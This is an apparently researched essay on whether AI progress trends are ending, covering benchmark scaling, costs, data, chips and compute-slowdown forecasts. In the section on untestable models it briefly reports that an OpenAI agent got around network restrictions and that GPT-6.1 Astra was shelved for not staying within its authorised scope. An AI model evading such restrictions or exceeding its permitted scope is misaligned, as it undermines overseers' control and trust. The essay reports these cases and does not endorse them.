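METR's new, longer tasks could cause a similar distortion at the other end of the scale. If each doubling of length adds twice as much difficulty there as it does for shorter tasks, perhaps because long projects need skills that short ones don't, the measured doubling time would go from four months to eight even though ability was improving at the same pace. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting estimated difficulty against human time whenever evaluators add longer tasks, which would reveal this change.

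Lewis bases his broader objection to AI scales on the claim that benchmark scores are only ordinal, meaning they show which of two models is better but not by how much. If three successive models score 40, 50 and 60, progress looks steady. Changing those scores to 1, 2 and 4 keeps the models in the same order but makes progress look like it is accelerating. Lewis says that without a reason to prefer one set of numbers, benchmarks can't be used to tell whether AI progress is speeding up or stalling.

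Steady gains on the ECI correspond closely to steady doubling of METR's time horizon, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both measures come from the same family of statistical models, in which an S-shaped curve links ability to success. The near-match between METR's published horizons and Nguyen and Fithian's ability score also suggests this relationship. If the S-shaped curve distorts the spacing between AI models, it could distort both series in the same way, and their agreement would be partly an artefact.

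Lewis's objection matters more for gradual changes than for sudden ones. If capability rises steadily until its growth rate halves on a particular day, any smooth relabelling of the scale stretches the gains just before and just after that day by nearly the same amount, so the growth rate still halves. But a suitable relabelling can turn a gradual slowdown into a straight line. This distinction helps only a little in practice, because it is hard to tell a sudden change from a gradual one with 20 noisy points, and the edge of the flat region in METR's data shows that real scales aren't always smooth.

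### Models that outsiders can't test

Charts of frontier models usually plot release dates, so a decision to wait looks the same as a failure to improve. OpenAI made several such decisions in 2026, none of which is evidence of a technical limit. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, and it held its largest planned training run until 28 August. It paused more training in September, after an agent got around network restrictions. Later that month Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

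If a company finishes a model but keeps it private, the chart should return to the old line once a successor comes out. A training pause delays the models themselves, so the trend continues at the same slope but below the old line. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, a two-week pause lowers the trend by about half a point, too little to see. A record that arrives three months late leaves a temporary gap of 3.5 points, enough to look like a slowdown.

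The flat stretch after the GPT-6.1 decision can't have lasted long, because Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.1's successor by November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names those two models as the top scorers on the ECI.

Data from inside the companies can show whether an apparent stall is only a gap in releases. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose when METR included unreleased models. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* lists OpenAI's published pretraining measurements, which include an unreleased model with a further gain over GPT-6.2. However, the forecaster Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's series is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data to test on.

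Outsiders get such data only when a company allows it. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, but Mother Jones points out that companies still decide whether to grant such access. METR also has limited capacity, so it sometimes skips a public model or measures it late. If a company discloses when it finished training a model, plotting the model at that date removes much of the distortion.

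### Rising scores, slower real work

Naam argues that AI charts mislead in the other direction. His evidence is OpenAI's record of how often its AI agents finish research tasks without human help, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. In the September post, he noted that the agents succeeded on 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes. He put the 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, with July no better than the period as a whole.

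To compare this with benchmarks, Naam used Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 80% success was about 4 hours, 16 times OpenAI's internal figure, and GPT-6 Astra's was about 11 hours. In November he repeated the comparison, again at 80% success, with newer figures and added Google's from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

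| Estimate or forecast | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of the same models, converted to METR's units | 33 | 41 |
| The original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI frontier on 1 September 2026, converted (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The first row is the fairest comparison because each company's internal results and benchmark scores are for the same models. The last row compares those internal results with the scores of the best model from any company, so the difference includes the gap between companies as well as the gap between benchmarks and real work.

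The size of these ratios is weak evidence of whether a trend is ending. If real work were always 33 times harder than benchmarks, both horizons would still double at the same rate. The slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October matters more, because it would mean the gap is widening.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more encouraging. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula can convert these rates into rough time horizons if all tasks in a group are assigned the length at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

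| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fall in log-odds per doubling of length (β) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon barely changed. Naam and OpenAI can therefore both be right, because the agents improved mostly on longer tasks and remained unreliable on short ones. A line always fits two points exactly, so we can't use the data to check these estimates. The 80% values are also extrapolated to tasks far shorter than two hours, though they are close to the 12 to 15 minutes that Naam reports.

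Naam considers three objections in an addendum, one of which is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. Converting ECI points to hours is certainly a stretch. The estimate of 26.7 hours is a little over three doublings, or about 16 ECI points, above the three hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview. If a doubling really took seven points instead of five, the estimate would fall to about 14 hours and the ratio of 133 to about 70. No plausible conversion rate removes the gap, though, because METR's three-hour measurement involves no conversion and is still about 15 times OpenAI's internal figure.

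Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. That could account for part of the last row of Naam's table but not the first, which doesn't involve Anthropic's models. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data on its own work, so outsiders can't tell whether its agents manage longer research tasks than OpenAI's. Naam pointed out in September that a graph Anthropic published shows AI leading or collaborating on more than 90% of its research tasks but completing none of them autonomously.

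The objection about impossible tasks is the strongest of the three. Real requests can be vague, lack necessary permissions or rest on an idea that doesn't work. The success rate on OpenAI's shortest tasks was 86%, so at most 14% of its tasks were impossible if the share is the same at every length. At that maximum, an agent would need to succeed on 93% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. With OpenAI's October figures, this would make the 80% horizon about five times shorter than it would be on possible tasks alone. Correcting for it would shrink a 33-fold gap to about sevenfold. The 50% horizon would change by a factor of only about 1.5, so it is the better series for tracking ability. But an impossible request is a real obstacle for someone who wants to leave an agent to work alone, and the 80% horizon reflects that.

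Other differences could matter as much. METR times contractors who are new to the task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. A job that would take an outsider four hours might count as one hour inside OpenAI, which would make the time horizons measured there shorter even though the work is just as hard. The mix of tasks can change too. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. With equal numbers of both, the overall success rate would be 52%. If the harder kind grew to three-quarters of the total, the rate would fall to 38.5% with no change in the agents. Researchers seem to be delegating more. The median researcher's daily use of AI rose 62% between September and October, to $2,400 at list prices. Publishing success rates for a fixed mix of tasks would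 remove this distortion.

Even after these allowances, there is good evidence that benchmarks overstate how well AI does real work. METR has acknowledged some of the reasons, which Nathan Witkin lists in Transformer: a program scores its tasks, few of them penalize mistakes or limit resources, and none involves dealing with other agents. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

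It is less clear that AI is improving more slowly at real work. OpenAI's record covers seven months at one company, and it shows rapid growth at 50% success and almost none at 80%. A forecast of how much AI will help researchers who check its output can reasonably assume a pace close to METR's. A forecast of AI that works unattended should use the 80% success rate and assume much slower growth until OpenAI or another company publishes a longer record.

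## Does a rising cost per gain show that a trend is ending?

The cost per gain is the extra spending it takes to raise a measure by one fixed step, such as one doubling of the time horizon or five points on the ECI. Charts like METR's show what each new AI model can do, but not how much money was spent to achieve it. If every record costs several times as much as the last, companies could run out of money while the line on the chart still looks straight. Some forecasters treat a rising cost per gain as an early warning that progress will slow.

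People in this debate often mean different things by cost. The record cost is the price of reaching a score that no model has reached before. The fixed-level cost is the price of matching an old score later, such as getting GPT-4's results today. The cost per task is what a user pays for one finished piece of work, which they can compare with a person's wage. Since 2024, the record cost has risen steeply while the fixed-level cost has fallen steeply. Researchers disagree about the cost per task.

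### Returns have diminished all along

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a formula that links a model's error to the compute that went into training it:

L = (C₀ / C)^γ

Here L is the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, C is the training compute, C₀ is a constant, and γ sets how fast the error falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.05, provided the developer adjusts the model's size and training data to suit the compute. Cutting the error by a fraction x then takes (1/(1 − x))^(1/γ) times as much compute.

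| Cut in error | Compute needed, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 |
| 10% | 8.2 |
| 20% | 87 |
| 50% | about 1 million |

A second 10% cut in loss takes another increase of about eightfold, so the two cuts need 68 times the original compute. Later versions of the formula add a floor to the loss, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and each cut takes more compute as a model approaches that floor.

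The ECI and METR's time horizon both accelerated after 2020, although someone who read this table that year could have concluded that progress was nearly over. Companies kept multiplying their compute, and under the formula, multiplying compute by the same factor each year cuts the error by the same percentage each year. If compute grows fourfold a year, the error falls by 6.7% every year. Steady progress has therefore always needed exponentially rising compute, so diminishing returns don't show when a trend will end.

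Computer chips followed the same pattern for decades. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They measured research effort by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, each doubling took about 18 times as much effort as in the early 1970s, but the doublings still came at much the same pace. For about forty years, then, rising effort did not mean that Moore's law was ending.

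This precedent is less reassuring about how long AI companies can keep paying. Chip research effort doubled roughly once a decade, which a growing industry can afford. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, doubling every nine and a half months.

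### When would cost run into a budget?

A trend is in trouble when its cost grows faster than budgets can. The spending growth it needs is

growth in spending = growth in effective compute / growth in efficiency

Effective compute accounts for better algorithms, so a method that gets the same result with half the chips doubles it. Efficiency includes both better algorithms and cheaper chips.

Suppose a trend needs effective compute to grow tenfold a year. Better algorithms supply a factor of 3 and cheaper chips a factor of 1.33, so effective compute per dollar grows fourfold and spending has to grow 2.5-fold. The largest training run costs $1 billion today, and the company behind it can afford at most $10 billion for one run.

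| Growth of the budget | Years until one run uses all of it | Pace of progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 60% of the old pace |
| 1.5-fold a year | 4.5 | 78% |
| 2-fold a year | 10.3 | 90% |
| 2.5-fold a year or more | never | 100% |

The last column assumes that the measure rises with the logarithm of effective compute and that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly, because researchers need compute to test new methods, so the real slowdown would be sharper.

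With a flat budget, the capability chart stays straight for two and a half years and then bends. The share of the budget spent on one run is a much earlier sign, rising from 10% to 25% after a year and 63% after two. A spending limit slows capability growth but doesn't stop it, as long as efficiency keeps growing. A shortage of chips or electricity could cause the same bend sooner.

### Old results get cheaper while records get dearer

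Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the record cost and the fixed-level cost of running models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a set of mock problems for AIME, an American mathematics contest. Companies charge for AI by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the cheapest price on offer, which they took from archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

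ln(price) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t

The logit is the log-odds of the score, and β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a constant score. The main fits left out any model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for the same score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
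| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

An interval that goes below 1 includes a price rise, so the SWE-bench data can't establish a fall.

Over the same months, the cost of running the record-setting model on these benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. This range is rough because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues explain how record costs can rise while prices fall. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

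They also estimated how much of the progress came from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when the cost of running the benchmark was held fixed. On the other two benchmarks, record scores rose only 12% and 14% faster than cost-adjusted scores. If budgets stopped growing, a trend like GPQA's would slow much more than the others.

Other estimates of how fast the cost of a fixed level of performance falls vary widely. An earlier Epoch AI study of prices per token found that they fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a later Epoch AI report on five benchmarks, estimates that the cost has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, highlights that report's most striking example. In January 2025, OpenAI's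 o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at about $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question.

The cost of reaching a given score may be falling more slowly than before. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news report on the Epoch AI study, gives a decline of 66% a quarter at first and 32% two years later. If the two years are counted from when a model first reached a score, the figures only show that the cost of reaching that score falls more slowly over time. If they are calendar years, efficiency gains have slowed overall, which would raise the spending a trend needs in the budget formula.

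### A slower fall in the price of a token

Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) seems to contradict these results. Zhu estimated each model's capability from 64 benchmarks, then calculated how the price per token changed at constant capability. That price fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Gundlach and colleagues' central figures correspond to yearly falls of about 80% to 90%.

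Most of the gap probably exists because Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu averaged over all the benchmarked models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. The rate of decline also depends on the level of capability. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price fell 1.7-fold a year for the lowest band of GPQA scores and 31-fold for the highest. Zhu found a similar but weaker pattern when looking only at the cheapest models, with the lowest price falling 1.6-fold a year for capability above the January 2025 median and 2.3-fold above the 75th percentile.

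A price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model needs. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task, but had only one measurement of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and used it for all the earlier months. Every interval included zero, and Zhu withdrew a per-task result from the first version of the paper. The study therefore can't confirm or contradict the falls that Roodman reports.

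Zhu's index stayed flat from January to July 2026, but that doesn't show that AI has stopped getting cheaper. The earlier decline came in steps when companies released new models, and half of it occurred in two months, so seven flat months are unremarkable.

### Ord on reinforcement learning

Toby Ord argues that costs will matter more now that companies rely on reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model gets a correction on every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether the final answer was right. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning might use compute only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining.

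Ord also compared reinforcement learning with inference, using two charts of AIME scores against compute that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more compute for inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Since the second slope is roughly half the first, Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also helps largely by letting a model make good use of longer answers, which the company or its customers pay for at every use.

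Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this but doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI's charts have only a few points and no numbers on the compute axis. The four scores above give a factor of about 4,300, so a small error in reading the slopes changes the answer a lot. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs. In a study at much smaller scale, one training method had more than twice the slope of another.

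Epoch AI also replies that the cost of reaching a given level of performance soon falls. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, and that December GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. Even with a higher price per token, the cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI concedes that small models trained to imitate large ones can be brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities. Its reply mainly explains why an ability becomes affordable a year or two after its debut, but the next record can still be unaffordable.

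Ord's argument led many people to expect slower progress in 2026. According to Wiblin, more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think, and the world didn't have enough chips to repeat that increase. That slowdown hasn't shown up in METR's time horizon or the ECI. Ord may still be right about how inefficient reinforcement learning was. Wiblin wasn't confident in the pessimistic argument, because companies had so far always found something else to scale when one input stopped producing gains.

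### What an hour of AI work costs

The rising length of tasks could also hide a rising price. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) defines a model's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human working time. If the horizon and the cost per task both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, AI becomes less competitive with people even though it can complete longer tasks.

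Ord couldn't answer the question from METR's total spending on each model, because METR runs a model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far longer. He instead used a METR chart of how each model's time horizon rises with spending. He found the point on each curve where the hourly cost was lowest, which he called the sweet spot, and compared that cost with the hourly cost near the top of the curve.

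| | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its curve flattens |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. A task 2.7 times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much. Half the attempts fail at a 50% horizon, so the cost per success is roughly double these figures.

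Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models, that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates, and that he hadn't plotted cost against release date. He thought the curves for OpenAI's models might show costs several times too high.

Redwood Research disputes the conclusion, arguing that bills have grown because models now do longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. It estimates that current frontier models do tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. Todd gives a similar figure for Anthropic's coding tools, about 30 cents for an hour-long task that would cost $30 in wages. Both are far below Ord's figures for o3 and GPT-5, probably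 in part because his prices were too high and his figures near the top of each curve include spending that bought very little. If the 3% estimate is right, paying someone to check the work will often cost more than the compute.

### The price of a 1% improvement

METR's expenditure horizon measures the cost of gains directly by comparing AI agents with people. For its NanoGPT test, METR (2026) estimated the cost of human work by interviewing two of the contest's most prolific contributors. They recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. Combined with an AI judge's estimates for the other records, this came to around 16 hours for each 1% cut, which METR puts at about $2,500, at $150 an hour.

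The cost of human progress in the contest had already risen sharply once. Each 1% improvement cost only about $200 over the first 18 records or so, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques. The cost rose about twelvefold once they had to invent their own, then stayed roughly flat while they halved the training time from three minutes to one and a half. A forecaster who saw the jump might have wrongly expected the contest to stall.

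METR describes this with a formula from the economist Charles Jones, one of the researchers behind the study of Moore's law:

growth rate of A = R·A^(−β)

A is the efficiency reached so far, R is research effort, and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. For A to grow at a steady rate, effort has to grow β times as fast as A. In Moore's law, effort grew almost 7% a year and transistor counts about 35%, which implies a β of about 0.2. The flat stretch in the NanoGPT contest implies a β near zero. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range and calls its evidence on effort very weak.

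AI agents hit diminishing returns much sooner than people. They found a few improvements cheaply and then spent thousands of dollars for little more, which is why the highest expenditure horizon was only $3,300, for Claude Opus 4.8. That figure depends heavily on the human estimate. It would be $120 if people could get a 1% improvement for $1,000, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The change from one model to the next matters more for judging whether a trend is ending than the shape of any one curve. GPT-5's horizon was $0 and GPT-5.5's was $2,300. If horizons stopped rising over a series of new models, that would be evidence of a slowdown, but The Decoder points out that METR's test didn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

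### Revenue against cost

Whether companies can keep paying depends mostly on revenue. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, while Cottier and colleagues estimated that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year. Dividing cost growth by revenue growth gives 0.75 for 2024 and 0.51 for 2025, so the largest training run probably took a shrinking share of revenue in both years. These ratios are approximate because Cottier and colleagues' estimate covers years before the boom in reinforcement learning and leaves out the cost of serving customers and of the experiments that precede a training run.

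Todd writes that renting a given amount of compute used to get about 30% cheaper each year, but that the price rose 30% in four months in early 2026. If chips in the budget example became 30% more expensive over a year instead of cheaper, spending would have to grow 4.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Todd thinks the increase may be a sign that AI work has become more valuable, in which case revenue would grow too.

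Costs growing faster than revenue for two years or more would be a real warning. One expensive model with modest gains, as critics described GPT-4.5, wouldn't be enough. Investors can cover a shortfall for a while, though Wiblin expects that to become difficult around 2032, when a single model could cost $1 trillion or more to train.

The other ratio to watch is the cost of a successful task divided by a person's wage for the same work. At Redwood Research's figure of 3%, buyers have little reason to care about cost. If the ratio doubled every year, it would reach 100% in about five years, and few customers would then pay for record performance. A forecaster who sees either ratio rising should estimate how many years remain before it reaches its limit, as in the budget table, and keep the old growth rate until then.

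## Does running short of data, chips or electricity show that a trend is ending?

Companies can also run short of inputs that money can't quickly buy, such as unused text, memory chips or connections to the power grid. Such a shortage ends a trend in results only if nothing can replace the scarce input and efficiency gains don't make up for what is missing. Showing that an input is scarce is much easier than showing that both conditions hold. The history of the forecast that AI companies would run out of text shows why these conditions matter.

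### The forecast that text would run out

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI published *Will we run out of data?* in 2022 and a heavily revised version in 2024. They estimated how much public text people have written, measured how fast training sets were growing, and worked out when the second would catch up with the first. In its simplest form the calculation is

years until the crossing = ln(S / D) / ln(g)

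Here S is the stock of text, D is the size of the largest training set today, and g is the factor by which training sets grow each year. The 2024 version estimated S at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and g at about 2.4. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. With that as D, the stock was 20 times the size of the training set, and the formula gives 3.4 years.

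| Assumption | Years from April 2024 | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion tokens, 2.4-fold growth | 3.4 | September 2027 |
| Stock of 600 trillion | 4.2 | mid-2028 |
| Stock of 1,000 trillion | 4.8 | early 2029 |
| Stock of 100 trillion | 2.2 | mid-2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens, 1.5-fold growth | 7.4 | September 2031 |

Villalobos and colleagues used a fuller model and got a central date of 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. If data use grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock of data delays that date by ln 2 / ln 2.4 years, or nine and a half months, whatever the stock's size. Slower growth in data use delays it much more.

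The same arithmetic explains why the forecast moved. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, with 2024 as the central date, because they counted only about 10 trillion tokens of it. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate about fivefold. They also found that a model can learn from the same text several times, which raised it by another factor of two to five. A stock 30 times as large should delay running out by 3.9 years, and the central date moved by four. Since even a large error in the stock shifts the date by only a few years, the important question is whether companies need to keep multiplying the amount of text they use.

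The projected crossing date also depends on the starting point. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) cites estimates that GPT-4's training data amounted to about 10 trillion words, or roughly 13 trillion tokens. Starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 instead of Llama 3's a year later gives an earlier crossing, in October 2026. Nobody outside the AI companies can check whether it happened then, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the datasets behind several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

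### What companies used instead

When new text runs short, the easiest substitute is to train on existing text again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to about four passes through the same text taught a model nearly as much as the same amount of new text, and that further passes soon added very little. The 300 trillion token figure already includes this gain, so forecasters shouldn't count it again.

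Another substitute is synthetic data, which models generate. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and observed what they called model collapse. Rare kinds of text disappeared first, and after several generations the output was close to nonsense.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that companies don't throw away their human text whenever they generate more. In a simple statistical model, they compared replacing the data at each generation with adding to it:

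error after n generations, replacing: n times the original

error after n generations, adding: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) times the original

The first grows without limit, but the second never exceeds about 1.64. Dohmatob and colleagues replied in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that a bounded error can still be a problem, because even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping. Both results concern unfiltered synthetic data. Developers can check a proof or run a program and discard the failures, so neither result is much evidence about synthetic mathematics and code.

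Ordinary prose is harder to check, and synthetic data has only partly replaced real data there. Microsoft generated most of the data for its small model Phi-4, released in December 2024, but Stanford HAI found in 2026 that synthetic data was still not replacing real data in pretraining. If companies were relying on synthetic data and models were collapsing, new base models should stop getting better at predicting human text. OpenAI's perplexity series, despite its weaknesses, shows that they are still improving.

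Licensed text adds quality more than quantity. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over about 500,000 pirated books. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review equates 100 million books with 10 trillion words, which would make those books 0.5% of GPT-4's training text. At the settlement's price of about $3,000 a book, a trillion new tokens would cost more than $22 billion. Other deals are much cheaper (Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year), but because they increase the stock of text by only a few percent at a time, none would move the crossing date by more than a few weeks.

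Reinforcement learning also avoids the text shortage. Companies build or buy environments, such as a simulated office or a software project with automatic tests, and the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks there. The scarce inputs are then good tasks and reliable graders, which people have to make. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, put the leading companies' spending on data made by people in the single-digit billions of dollars. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year.

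The text shortage was probably real, but it didn't end the trends in results. Growth in both the ECI and METR's time horizon sped up in 2024, the year Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called data the fossil fuel of AI. Reinforcement learning gets much less out of each unit of compute than pretraining does, so companies that replace text with reinforcement learning environments depend more heavily on chips.

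### If compute grows more slowly

A compute shortage should do more damage than a text shortage, because companies use compute both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's chart. They begin with

Y = F(A·C)

where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A measures how much the best algorithms multiply the effect of that compute. F can be any smooth function. For A they use a more general version of the Jones formula that METR applied to the NanoGPT contest:

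dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here research effort is E, the compute that researchers use for experiments, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. As before, β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. After a settling-in period, which Whitfill and colleagues put at some months, this equation makes algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of experimental compute:

growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

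Differentiating the first equation gives

growth of Y = ε · (growth of C + growth of A)

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of the total, both grow as fast as total compute, and the result is

growth of Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of total compute

Time horizons and compute each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, which is possible in this model only if ε was constant. If ε stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. With estimates of 0.454 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β, the horizon should grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale. In OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, the two grew at nearly the same rate.

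This result is more pessimistic than Ho and colleagues' estimate that progress would continue at about half its pace with training compute held fixed. They assumed that algorithms would keep improving regardless, while Whitfill and colleagues make algorithms depend on compute. Progress in the first year or two after compute suddenly stopped growing would probably fall between the two estimates, because A's growth rate falls only gradually in the second equation when E is constant. If β were 1 and algorithms began by improving 3.5-fold a year, that growth rate would take about nine months to halve.

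### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose models come in several sizes but share nearly the same algorithms. Newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so comparing models from different years wouldn't isolate the effect of compute. If ε is constant, a plot of log time horizon against log training compute should be a straight line within each family, with the same slope in both.

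The plot was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute. After allowing each model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the remaining variation. The points levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

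Whitfill and colleagues have good reasons not to consider the test decisive. It covers two model families, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The Llama horizons were measured directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than usual. Whitfill and colleagues also use the slope to estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

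A curve that bends downwards fitted slightly better than a straight line, explaining 97% of the variation. If the bend is real, each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last, and a slowdown in compute growth would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

### One-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its old rate. In their projection, total compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI systems would reach a 50% horizon of one working month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

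The more distant a milestone is when the slowdown begins, the longer the delay:

delay = (1/s − 1) · R

If growth falls to a quarter of its old pace, a milestone that was six months away at the old rate arrives 18 months late, and one two years away arrives six years late. A slowdown therefore changes forecasts for next year much less than forecasts for the mid-2030s, which can be wrong by a decade.

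Progress since November 2025 has already made the 2033 date for a one-month horizon less plausible. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours in April 2026, and reaching a working month of about 167 hours would take 3.4 more doublings. Frontier models would get there around May 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months, or in spring 2028 at the old pace of seven months. The slowdown in OpenAI's projections would come too late to delay this milestone much, although it could still delay longer ones. These dates are rough because the 16-hour estimate is at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

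### The assumption that AI doesn't speed up its own research

In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, so adding researchers or AI systems that do their work wouldn't help. They state that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI so fast that progress accelerates without extra chips. They say their model is accurate only until such a process begins.

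They also tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on both compute and staff. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and at that rate halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Staff could matter more if AI systems did much of the research. If the effective amount of labour grew tenfold a year, time horizons would grow faster to begin with under the same formula, and halving the growth of compute would slow them by only about 30%.

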